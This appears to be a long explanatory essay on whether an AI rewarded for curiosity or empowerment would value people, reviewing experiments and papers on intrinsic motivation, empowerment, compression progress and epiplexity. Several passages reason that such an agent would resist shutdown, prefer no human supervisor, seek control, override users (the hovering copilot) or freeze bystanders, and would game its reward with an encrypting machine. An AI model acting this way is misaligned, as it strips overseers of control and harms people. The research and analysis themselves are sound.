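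Experiments with real people are rarer. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) trained the humanoid robot Pepper on 14 days of encounters in places such as a cafeteria. The robot could wait, look at someone, wave or offer a handshake. A second network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow. The robot received a reward of 1 when all three predictions were right and lost 0.1 when all three were wrong, which is the opposite of rewarding surprise.

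People accepted 51% of the trained robot's handshakes, compared with 17% when it acted at random, and it learned to wait when people were busy or walking away. But when Qureshi and colleagues increased the penalty for wrong predictions, the robot became less likely to wave or offer its hand. Both actions can change what people are doing, which makes their reactions harder to predict. The robot could also earn its reward by waiting when nobody was there. This is a small example of Mowshowitz's worry that an AI that wants to understand people may prefer them to be simple. An agent rewarded for predicting people correctly has a reason to keep them predictable or to avoid them.

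Unlike the scripted spheres and caregiver, people also learn from those who study them. *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that when several agents act in the same environment, their influence often makes each agent's observations look random. *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that existing curiosity rewards often fail to distinguish randomness from meaningful novelty or to account for what can be learned from a partner's new behaviour. A partner that keeps changing could give an agent rewarded for progress something new to learn, but only if the agent can keep up.

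*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) tested whether curiosity makes two learning agents prefer each other's company. Each agent moved along a circle and felt the same signal whenever it crossed its partner, the partner's "shadow" or a fixed object. The shadow moved exactly as the partner did, a short distance away, but the partner felt nothing when the other agent crossed its shadow. Human pairs given this task spend most of their time with each other.

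Each agent also had a network that predicted, with confidence *p*, whether the agent would feel the signal next. The curiosity reward was 1 − *p* for a correct prediction and *pⁿ* for a wrong one, where *n* is a power that makes the reward rise steeply near certainty. Once the network predicted well, the agent therefore got the most reward by making the network's confident predictions fail. The agents briefly showed a strong preference for each other early in training, but over five runs they developed no lasting preference.

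According to Fernando and colleagues, this happened because every predictor has limits, and an agent can find surprises at those limits without a partner, for example by repeatedly leaving an object and coming back to it. Such an agent is more like the infant with the pink ball than like an agent seeking learning progress, because it is rewarded for prediction mistakes rather than for improvement.

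Two other rewards did make the agents prefer each other. One was for imitating a partner and being imitated, and the other was for influencing a partner and being influenced in return. A fixed object offered neither reward, because it can't respond. Rewarding influence alone kept the agents together just as well. Both partners were programs, though, so these rewards favour anything that responds in the right way, human or not.

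Influence may matter in human exploration too. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based. People who explored more successfully also tended to reach more varied situations and to have more control over what could happen next. Information gain was not consistently related to their progress.

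## Would an agent that seeks control over its future prefer people to noise?

An agent that seeks control would prefer people to noise, as long as the people respond to it in ways it can predict. Noise has no value to it because its actions don't affect the noise. But the agent would prefer a machine that always does what it's told to a person who does the same things less reliably, and a person who gets in the agent's way can leave it with less control than if nobody were there.

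### Control measured in bits

The usual measure of this kind of control is empowerment. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a goal that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium in much the same way that high rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, by bringing more options.

They measured options by treating the world as a communication line that runs from the agent's actions to its own sensors. The agent sends a signal by choosing an action *A* and receives it as a later observation *S*′. Its empowerment is the capacity of that line, the largest amount of information that can get through:

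empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*′), where I(*A*; *S*′) = H(*S*′) − H(*S*′ | *A*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, H(*S*′) is the entropy of the later observation, and H(*S*′ | *A*) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. *A* can also be a sequence of actions, with *S*′ as the observation at the end. The formula has the same form as the one for expected information gain, but it measures how much an observation reveals about what the agent did, not about which hypothesis is true.

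The maximum matters when several actions do the same thing. Suppose five buttons all bring up the same picture, and five others each bring up a different one. An agent that pressed all ten equally often would see the shared picture half the time and send 2.16 bits per press. If it instead chose each of the six pictures equally often, it would send log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, which is the maximum and therefore its empowerment.

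If chance plays no part in what happens, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes in detail Klyubin and colleagues' best-known illustration, a maze of 10 by 10 squares. An agent that can take five steps has 3.46 bits of empowerment in the worst starting square, from which it can reach 11 places, and 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach about 46.

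The agent doesn't have to use any of these options. Salge and colleagues begin their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open. An agent that seeks empowerment could likewise want people within reach without ever asking them for anything.

### Buttons, people and machines

If each of ten buttons always brings up its own picture, the agent can choose among ten outcomes, and its empowerment is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Suppose instead that every button brings up a random picture from the same collection. The pictures are just as varied, but they don't depend on which button the agent presses, so H(*S*′) equals H(*S*′ | *A*) and the empowerment is zero.

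A person who will carry out any of eight requests without error gives the agent log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the person makes a mistake 20% of the time, and is equally likely to do any of the seven other things, the agent can still make all eight results equally likely, so H(*S*′) is still 3 bits. But once the agent has made a request, the right result has a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one about 0.029, which leaves 1.28 bits of uncertainty. The person therefore gives the agent 3 − 1.28 = 1.72 bits.

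| What the agent can use | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Ten buttons, each with its own fixed picture | 3.32 |
| Ten buttons that each bring up a random picture | 0 |
| A switch that turns a screen of static on or off | 1 |
| A machine that carries out any of eight commands without error | 3 |
| A person who carries out any of eight requests without error | 3 |
| The same person with a 20% error rate | 1.72 |
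| The same person with a 50% error rate | 0.60 |
| A person who carries out any of 1,000 requests with a 20% error rate | 7.25 |

The television with a remote control distracted agents rewarded for surprise. It would hardly interest an agent that seeks control over its future, because the agent could decide whether the channel changed but not what came on next.

People do best in the last row because they can do many different things. A careless person who understands a thousand requests gives the agent more control than a perfect machine that understands eight. People would lose this advantage to a machine with the same range, which would give the agent 9.97 bits if it made no errors.

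A person can still be useful to an agent that has a machine. If the agent can use both at once, their bits are added together, so the eight-command machine and the person with a 20% error rate give it 4.72 bits. Two such machines would give it 6. The agent therefore has reason to keep people if they use none of its resources, but it may prefer another machine if it could use the same resources for that. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure for such comparisons, empowerment per joule of energy.

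### Why control is not novelty

The panel of fixed pictures still provides 3.32 bits of empowerment on the thousandth day, long after an agent rewarded for surprise, information gain or learning progress would have left. Salge and colleagues call empowerment a complement to curiosity, because it identifies good places to be but doesn't encourage exploration. An agent that seeks empowerment will stay in a place it hardly understands if it has enough control there.

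Seeking empowerment would solve one problem with Musk's argument, which is that a curious AI may get bored with people once it can predict them. An agent that seeks empowerment would value people more as it learned how they respond, and would not tire of them. But it would value them for doing what it asks. Musk hopes an AI will want to see how humanity evolves, while this agent would mostly find unexpected changes in people a nuisance, since it would have to relearn how to get results from them.

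Its interest could also disappear if it became powerful enough. In the 10-by-10 maze, an agent that can take 100 steps can reach any square from any other, so it has the same empowerment wherever it stands and no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An AI that could already bring about anything its sensors can distinguish would gain nothing from having people around or from getting rid of them.

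### How programs estimate empowerment

The standard way to calculate empowerment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to evaluate every sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly 10 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by working backwards. If the agent's actions control what happens, somebody who sees the result should be able to work out what the agent did. Their program trains a neural network, the decoder, to do this:

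1. The program picks a sequence of actions at random and observes where it leads.
2. The decoder sees the start and the end and gives a probability to each sequence that might have led from one to the other.
3. Training raises the probability that the decoder gives to the true sequence.
4. The program shifts its choices towards sequences that the decoder can identify, while keeping them varied.
5. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of each situation directly, and the agent plans its real behaviour to reach situations with high estimates.

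The estimate is the entropy of the chosen actions plus the average logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the right answer. For the panel with fixed pictures, a perfect decoder gives log₂ 10 + log₂ 1 = 3.32 bits. For the panel with random pictures, no decoder can do better than one in ten, so the estimate is log₂ 10 + log₂ 0.1 = 0 bits.

A poor decoder makes the estimate too low but, apart from sampling error, never too high. If the decoder gives the right button on the first panel a probability of only one half, the estimate drops to 2.32 bits. So an agent that does not yet understand how people respond will underestimate what they could do for it, and they may at first look no better than noise.

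### When people get in the way

In one of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments, an agent shares a grid with a box. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, the agent's empowerment is higher near the box, because it can bring about more distinguishable outcomes there. If the box can't be moved, the agent's empowerment is lower nearby, because the box blocks its path. A person who merely stands in the way would lower the agent's empowerment for the same reason.

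People can also lower an agent's empowerment by being unpredictable. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two discs moving towards each other. The first disc chose the direction that would give it the most empowerment over the next four steps. The second either moved in a straight line, which the first disc's model predicted correctly, or turned at random.

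When the second disc moved in a straight line, the first did little to avoid it, and most of the first disc's paths ended in a collision. Only three did when the second disc turned at random. The first disc was avoiding an encounter whose outcome it couldn't control, rather than damage, since collisions were harmless bounces.

Salge and colleagues suggest that a robot assistant with this motive would keep its distance from people, because they are hard to predict. A robot that learned how a particular person walks could safely come closer. They also speculate that a robot planning further ahead might approach people to learn how they behave, since this would give it more control in later encounters. An agent that looked only a few steps ahead would treat a stranger much like any other source of noise.

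People who can overrule the agent are a bigger problem for it. Suppose it controls the eight-command machine, worth 3 bits, and a human supervisor can stop any command:

- If the supervisor always forbids the same three commands, the agent can still choose among five results and "nothing happens". Its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.
- If the supervisor stops half of all commands at random, it is 1.5 bits.
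- If the supervisor switches the machine off for good, it is zero.

An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore prefer a supervisor with fixed rules to one who uses judgement, and no supervisor to either. It would also have a reason to resist shutdown. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes how Mohamed and Rezende's method made a simulated prey animal avoid its predator. Nobody had told the animal to survive, but death would have ended its control over what happened next.

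Agents that all seek empowerment don't always come into conflict. Salge and colleagues' survey summarises work by Philippe Capdepuy in which some situations resemble zero-sum games, where one agent can gain only at another's expense, while in others all the agents end up with high empowerment. In one simulation, agents that could sense only each other formed groups, because empty space gave their sensors nothing to respond to. They also kept some distance, because tightly packed agents could not move. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the definition of empowerment for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several that affect each other, so there is no simple rule for predicting the outcome.

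### Would a curious AI seek power anyway?

Musk wants an AI that seeks understanding, and such an AI might seem to have no interest in control. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the two go together. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a version that learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi reinterpret part of its objective as an estimate of empowerment, which in simplified notation is

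estimated empowerment = I(actions; future) − Σ KL(π*‖ζ)

where π* is the best possible behaviour, ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, and the sum runs over the steps in the plan. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π*, the divergence between them falls to zero, and the estimate rises.

Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that such agents seek power for its own sake as well as for the rewards it can bring. Given two regions with the same immediate reward, such an agent would choose the one that left it more possible actions. They say the concern applies even to "an AI scientist pursuing scientific truth purely out of intellectual curiosity".

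The equation doesn't fully support this. When the divergence falls to zero, the estimate rises to equal the true amount of information that the agent's actions carry into the future, but that true amount doesn't have to grow. A prisoner, for example, could learn to predict their own behaviour perfectly without gaining any freedom. The paper is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and that its hypotheses already include the true environment.

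The warning about the AI scientist is plausible for a simpler reason. An AI that wants to learn can learn more with more laboratories, computers and energy, but it can't learn anything after being switched off. Its curiosity would therefore give it a motive to seek control even if it didn't value control for its own sake.

### Rewarding the human's empowerment

Some researchers reward an AI for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. Musk's suggestion that an AI could maximise humanity's freedom of action is similar.

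*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach in a simulation where heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. One kind of assistant tried to infer the person's goal from their movements, and another tried only to increase the number of situations the person could reach. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

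| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Infers the goal from all possible places | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

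Guessing the goal was faster when the assistant had a short, correct list of candidates. When it guessed wrong, it sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, so both stayed stuck.

Du and colleagues also tried the method with 20 real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A program called the copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Its training reward included a bonus for the variety of places the lander could reach from its current position, a rough, quickly calculated substitute for empowerment. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

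The bonus had to be small, because when Du and colleagues gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering. A lander in the air can still reach many more places than one on the ground, so hovering kept the player's options open.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of problem by changing what the assistant measures. Their "effective empowerment" uses the actions that the person tends to take instead of the maximum in Klyubin and colleagues' formula, so an option that the person would never use adds nothing. The program estimates this quantity with neural networks that learn which situations tend to follow which human actions.

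They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's place. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 when the assistant used the new method, 69.3 when it acted at random and 5.1 when it used Du and colleagues' method. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins, and Du and colleagues' method again did worse than random actions. We can't conclude from these results that the assistant would help real people, who may behave differently from the program.

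Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average level of success if people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and the assistant looks far enough ahead. Real goals are much less evenly spread. Myers and colleagues themselves give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that protected the family's options might discourage them from having children.

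This problem comes from the definition of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the formula for a person's empowerment contains no goal, and that the maximum is a way to score a situation, not a model of what the person will do. Two situations can have the same score even if one contains everything the person cares about and the other contains only things they would never choose.

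### Helping one person at another's expense

It also matters whose empowerment an assistant increases. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to a grid like the one in Du and colleagues' experiment. The assistant worked for a simulated user while the bystander, also simulated, pursued their own goals on the same 5-by-5 grid. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. For each kind of assistant, the table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

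| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for inferring and serving the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed bystanders in several ways without any reward for doing so. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box trapping them there, because the user had no reason to go to that corner.

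The difference in the last row probably comes from how each assistant treated the bystander's movements. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated them as noise that interfered with the user's plans, and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for the disturbance and gained less by preventing it.

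Giving equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each of them could take, and somebody would have to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

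### Cannell's case for empowering humanity

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, makes the most ambitious case for this approach in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that nearly everyone wants more wealth, health, power and options for the future, even though people disagree about what to do with them. He concludes that a safe AI would only need to empower people, who could then pursue their values for themselves, so it would not need a detailed model of those values.

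The "almost" in the title refers to short-term desires. Eating a good meal or taking a holiday uses up resources that could have provided more options later, so an AI that cared only about empowerment would always advise against it. Cannell thinks an AI would need a separate model of such desires, but that this would be much easier to build than a model of everything people want in the long run. He also concedes that, because power is useful for almost any goal, a selfish AI and a helpful one might behave alike for a long time, so people could not easily tell them apart.

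The post drew many replies, including a long one, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, covering points of agreement and disagreement. One objection is that an AI could increase people's empowerment by changing them, such as by brainwashing them into wanting power more. Cannell answers that an AI far more capable than humans could create wealth for them directly, which would work better than making them good at acquiring it. That may be true of wealth, but changing people could still raise their measured empowerment further.

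Other critics argue that empowerment can conflict with what people want, most clearly in the case of suicide, and that an AI might leave people worse off if it removed every difficulty from their lives. They accept that empowerment could be a useful part of an AI's goal but think maximising it would be dangerous. The copilot that refused to land is a small example of what they fear, from a game with only six possible actions.

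The hardest disagreement is about mistakes, because people with more options can also do themselves more harm, for example with an addictive drug. Cannell replies that addiction takes away far more options than it offers, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would help people avoid it. But a perfectly rational person can always decline the drug, so for them access to it is just one more harmless option. To recognise the danger, the AI needs a model of how real people make bad decisions, and critics say that building this model is most of the problem Cannell hoped to avoid.

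## Could a curious agent build better sources of information than people?

A capable curious agent could probably build something that gave it far more reward than people do. The best-known example is a machine that encrypts a long row of zeros and later reveals the key. An agent rewarded for compression progress, the number of bits by which it shortens its description of past data, could earn billions of bits from this machine without learning anything worth knowing. Some newer measures of interestingness assign the machine almost no value, but they still assign a high value to simulations that the agent could run for itself.

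### Science and art as compression

Compression progress is Schmidhuber's most general version of curiosity. The agent stores everything it has ever observed and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces the whole record. Anything it can't predict has to go into the program as raw data. In the simplest version of Schmidhuber's formula,

reward = length of the old program − length of the new program

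where both lengths are in bits and both programs reproduce the same record.

Suppose the record contains 1,000 measurements of falling objects at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. If the agent discovers the law of gravity, it can store the law in, say, 500 bits and each measurement's small deviation from the law in 5 bits. The new description takes 5,500 bits, so the agent's reward is the 14,500 bits it saves. With a million measurements, the same law would save almost 15 million bits. The average saving per measurement is about 15 bits in both cases, but the reward is the total saving, so it depends on how much past data the discovery shortens.

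Schmidhuber's example from science is gravity. Newton's law compresses many observations of falling apples, and Einstein's theory compresses them further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. He thinks art works the same way. An artist combines familiar things so that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, and the audience enjoys finding the connection. Jokes do this too. He also applies the idea to juggling. When he learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

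In this theory, an observer finds beauty in things it can describe briefly, such as a short proof or a face close to the average of the faces it has seen. But it finds them interesting only while its descriptions of them are still getting shorter.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy something most when their predictions are improving fastest. But even if compression progress fully explained why people like science and art, an agent rewarded for it would choose whatever produced the most compression progress, which might be neither science nor art.

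### The machine that encrypts zeros

Yudkowsky made this objection at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By his account, Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as the best goal to give an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would get more reward from a machine that works like this:

1. The machine picks a random key of 256 bits and keeps it hidden.
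2. It encrypts a billion zeros with the key and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the agent can't tell this stream from coin tosses, so it has to store all billion bits.
3. The machine reveals the key.
4. The agent replaces the stored stream with the instruction to encrypt a billion zeros using that key.
5. The machine picks a new key and starts again.

The instruction takes 256 bits for the key and about 30 for the number of zeros. The agent also has to store the encryption program, but only once. From the second key on, each round therefore shortens the record by 1,000,000,000 − 286 = 999,999,714 bits.

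The agent can't avoid the wait by guessing the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a computer testing a trillion trillion per second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. The machine must pick the key itself, because an agent that already had the key in its records could compress the stream immediately.

A person can't compete with this machine. Learning to predict English saves the agent about 3.75 bits per character, so it would need about 267 million characters to save a billion bits. A fast typist would take ten months to produce that much without a break. After that, the agent would get almost no reward from new English text, because it would store the text in the short form from the start. The machine could send a billion bits over a home internet connection in ten seconds, and the agent would get the full reward every time.

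Subtracting the growth of the record from the reward would stop the agent from gaining reward from the encrypted stream, but the agent would then do best in a dark room where nothing happened. It would lose a billion bits of reward when the stream arrived, and the key would only restore them. It would also lose reward for almost every other new observation, including anything a person does, because each one makes the record longer.

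Nobody seems to have tried the machine on a real agent, and most of the curious agents built so far couldn't use it. Their world models are neural networks that learn gradually from examples, and showing them a key would not teach them to run the encryption program. To use the machine, an agent must be able to write programs and count them as descriptions of its data. A superintelligence could presumably do that, and could also work out that the machine was worth building.

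### How much depends on computing power

An agent with unlimited computing power would get very little from the machine. An ideal Bayesian agent that seeks information gain starts with 256 bits of uncertainty about the key, so it can't gain more from the machine than from learning the results of 256 fair coin tosses. It would test every key against the stream and identify the right one after seeing roughly the first 256 bits. It could then predict the remaining bits, and it would learn nothing new when the key was revealed.

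*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) gives a similar example, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence that looks random. If it stretches a seed of *n* bits into 2*n* bits, an agent that obtains the seed can halve the length of its description of the sequence. Most people would find this very dull, but the agent can make the reward as large as it likes by using a longer seed.

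Looks points out that the reward depends on how the agent counts the time a program takes to run. If running time is free, the agent can describe the sequence with a program that tries every seed until one fits. That program is already short, so obtaining the seed gains nothing. Schmidhuber also suggests a cost that includes time:

cost = length of the program + log₂(running time)

so that halving the running time is worth as much as saving 1 bit. The table applies these rules to the billion encrypted zeros, leaving out the encryption program itself.

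| How the agent counts | Bits before it has the key | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only programs it can finish running | 1,000,000,000 | 286 | 999,999,714 |
| Any program, with running time free | about 286 | 286 | about 0 |
| Any program, with running time charged as above | about 552 | about 319 | about 233 |

(The last row assumes that testing a key takes about 1,000 steps and that producing the whole stream takes about 10 billion.)

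Looks calculates that, in his own example, penalising computation time would reduce the reward from *n* bits to about log *n*. This seems too low, because he appears to leave out the roughly *n* bits of the sequence that the searching program has to store to recognise the right seed. Including them brings the reward back to about *n* bits. In the machine with the billion zeros, however, penalising computation time does remove nearly all the reward, because the key is so much shorter than the stream.

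Neither way of counting helps a real agent much, because both give it credit for a program that it could never finish running. Looks similarly argues that compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which are the ones with the problem. He suggests giving each kind of data a weight in advance, with zero for pseudorandom sequences and more for books or human faces. This would work if someone chose the right weights, but the agent would then be interested in people because its designers had made it so, and Musk's argument is supposed to work without that.

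Looks also argues that compression progress doesn't fully explain human taste. People tend to discount future rewards hyperbolically, so a reward *r* available in *t* days feels worth roughly *r*/(1 + *t*). Someone offered 6 units today or 10 tomorrow compares 6 with 5 and takes the 6. If asked ten days in advance, they compare 0.55 with 0.83 and prefer the 10. Looks thinks people therefore like art that reveals its patterns slowly, since it stops them from rushing through the pleasure. An AI need not have this weakness, so what people find absorbing may be a poor guide to what a compression-seeking AI would look at.

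Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing these ideas, but Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a reply to the objection.

### Why the agent would not get bored

Most people would lose interest in the machine after the second or third key. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), an essay by Yudkowsky, tries to explain this kind of boredom. People don't mind repeating very basic things, such as breathing, or very general ones, such as learning from evidence, but they can't stand repeating things in between, such as playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever. Changing the colour of the pixels slightly each time would not help, because people would still recognise the level.

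Each new encryption key produces a stream that differs from every earlier one in about half its bits, so a reward that counts bits treats each stream as a new discovery. To get bored as a person would, the agent would have to recognize that all the streams are made the same way, and the formula for compression progress doesn't require that.

Yudkowsky disagrees with the argument that any efficient agent gets bored because it needs to explore to find better ways of reaching its goals. He says exploring is only a means for such an agent. It would look for the best method for a while, then use the best one it had found over and over, spending less and less time on the search. By this reasoning, an agent that maximises compression progress might explore widely until it thought of the machine and then stop, because the machine never runs out and the agent would have no need to find another source.

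The essay also considers aliens who get bored more easily than people do. They might look at one day in one person's life and ignore the rest of humanity. An AI could react the same way if it found most differences between people no more important than differences in the shades of pixels.

Readers of the essay objected that plenty of people happily go bowling or play Mario Kart thousands of times, so the boredom it describes may be partly Yudkowsky's own. This makes human boredom harder to define, and therefore to build into an AI.

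### Measures that ignore randomness

If counting bits of progress leads the agent to prefer the machine to people, a designer could instead try to measure how much structure a source contains. Two older measures do this for an observer with unlimited computing power.

Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the time that a nearly shortest program for a piece of data takes to produce it. Noise is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. The encrypted stream is also shallow because a short program containing the key produces it quickly. A long simulation is deep if there is no shortcut to its result. People are probably deep too, since a short program that produced a human being might have to simulate much of evolution.

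Sophistication is the length of the structural part of the data's best description. This part describes the simplest set in which the data would be a typical member. For noise, that is the set of all sequences of the same length, which takes very few bits to describe. The encrypted stream belongs to the set of all streams the machine could produce, which is also easy to describe.

A rich simulation can have low sophistication too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two fluids mixing. The swirls look very complicated, but someone with unlimited computing power could reproduce them from simple laws and random starting conditions. The same may be true of people, if simple physical laws and enough random detail could produce them. Proof can't settle the matter, because a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that no one can prove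 that the sophistication of any particular data exceeds a fixed limit. Finzi and colleagues note that this limit is often only a few thousand bits.

Neither measure rates noise or the encrypting machine highly, but both describe what an unlimited observer would find. A real AI would have to study swirls and people without being able to recreate them from the laws of physics.

### Expecting the next discovery

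Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that existing measures of interestingness come too late, because the agent finds out how much it could learn from something only after spending the effort. They define interestingness as the compression progress the agent can expect from further effort.

They imagine the agent's best description getting shorter as it is allowed more computation. The length stays level until the agent finds a new pattern, then drops. Their main result relates the chance of another drop to how much more complex the agent's models have become since the last one. In two of the three kinds of world they consider, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves that chance. After ten bits without a drop, the chance is about a thousandth of what it was.

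The third kind of world favours data that programs can produce quickly. There, the theory predicts almost no further progress, because the agent would already have found any quick way to shorten the data.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the theory by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. In all three, recent progress was a sign of more to come. According to the theory, how recently the last discovery was made matters far more than the size and number of earlier ones.

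On this account, pure noise is uninteresting because it never yields a discovery. People could remain interesting for a long time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe living systems and the weather as almost endless sources of patterns, where each discovery reveals new puzzles. But they describe some artificial objects the same way, such as the Mandelbrot set, a fractal generated by a short formula, and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. They don't say whether the natural or the artificial sources would stay interesting longer.

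The encrypting machine does very well by this standard. An agent that has just received a key has made a great deal of progress, and if it has watched several rounds, it has good reason to expect another key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object most interesting when it helps the agent shorten its description of what it already knows, as a key does. Predicting progress helps an agent avoid wasted effort, but it doesn't correct a reward function that rewards the wrong kind of progress.

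### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which includes a limit on computing power. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they choose the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + average of log₂(1 / *P*(data))

where *P*(data) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the randomness that remains for an observer with that much time. For noise, the best program says only that every sequence is equally likely. It is very short, so noise has almost no epiplexity however long it goes on.

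The same is true of the encrypted stream. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with limited computing power, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has close to the maximum randomness and almost no epiplexity. Once the agent has the key, it can predict the stream exactly, but the only program it needs is the encryption program, which is the same for every key. An agent rewarded for adding to the epiplexity of its data would therefore receive perhaps a few thousand bits of reward from the machine, once, whereas it would receive nearly a billion for every key if it were rewarded for compression progress.

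To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and measure how their error falls. A rough version adds up the difference between the error at each moment and the final error. This gives about 10.7 million bits for the earlier example of an agent learning English in six rounds of a million characters each. Random letters would score zero, because the error never falls. A simple but unfamiliar pattern would score very little, because the error drops quickly and then levels off.

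By this kind of estimate, text from the web contained more structure than the same amount of data from chess games or small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. This result favors people, who wrote the text. But an agent could use an archive of text after its writers had died, and nobody compared the text with the most structured data that a machine could generate.

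Very simple programs can generate a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 updates under a given rule. Each rule takes only 8 bits to specify and updates every cell according to its own state and its two neighbours'. One rule was easy to learn and another looked like noise. A third, rule 54, produced patterns that the model kept learning throughout training.

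The same thing happens in games. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and no human games, and ended up with megabytes of knowledge about how to play well.

A curious AI could learn from its own simulations even though it would know how they worked. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, explains that a simulated financial crisis can teach a great deal to a program that sees only the results, but that there may be almost nothing left to learn if the program also has the simulator's code. However, the code helps only an agent that has enough computing power to run it. In the Game of Life, an observer without time to calculate every step has to learn about the shapes that appear, how they move and what happens when they collide.

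Finzi and colleagues saw both situations with rule 54. As they gave a model more computing power, it learned more of these patterns. Beyond a certain point, a model that worked through the updates one by one did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. To keep a simulation interesting, an AI would therefore have to make it too big to calculate in full, which would be easy.

### A rival made to be learned

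The table compares the four sources on each measure. The entries for people are judgements, since nobody has calculated any of these quantities for a person.

| Measure | Noise | A person | Encrypting machine | Rich simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression progress, limited agent | None | High at first, then falling | Almost a billion bits per key | High while new patterns appear |
| Logical depth | Low | Probably high | Low | High if there is no shortcut |
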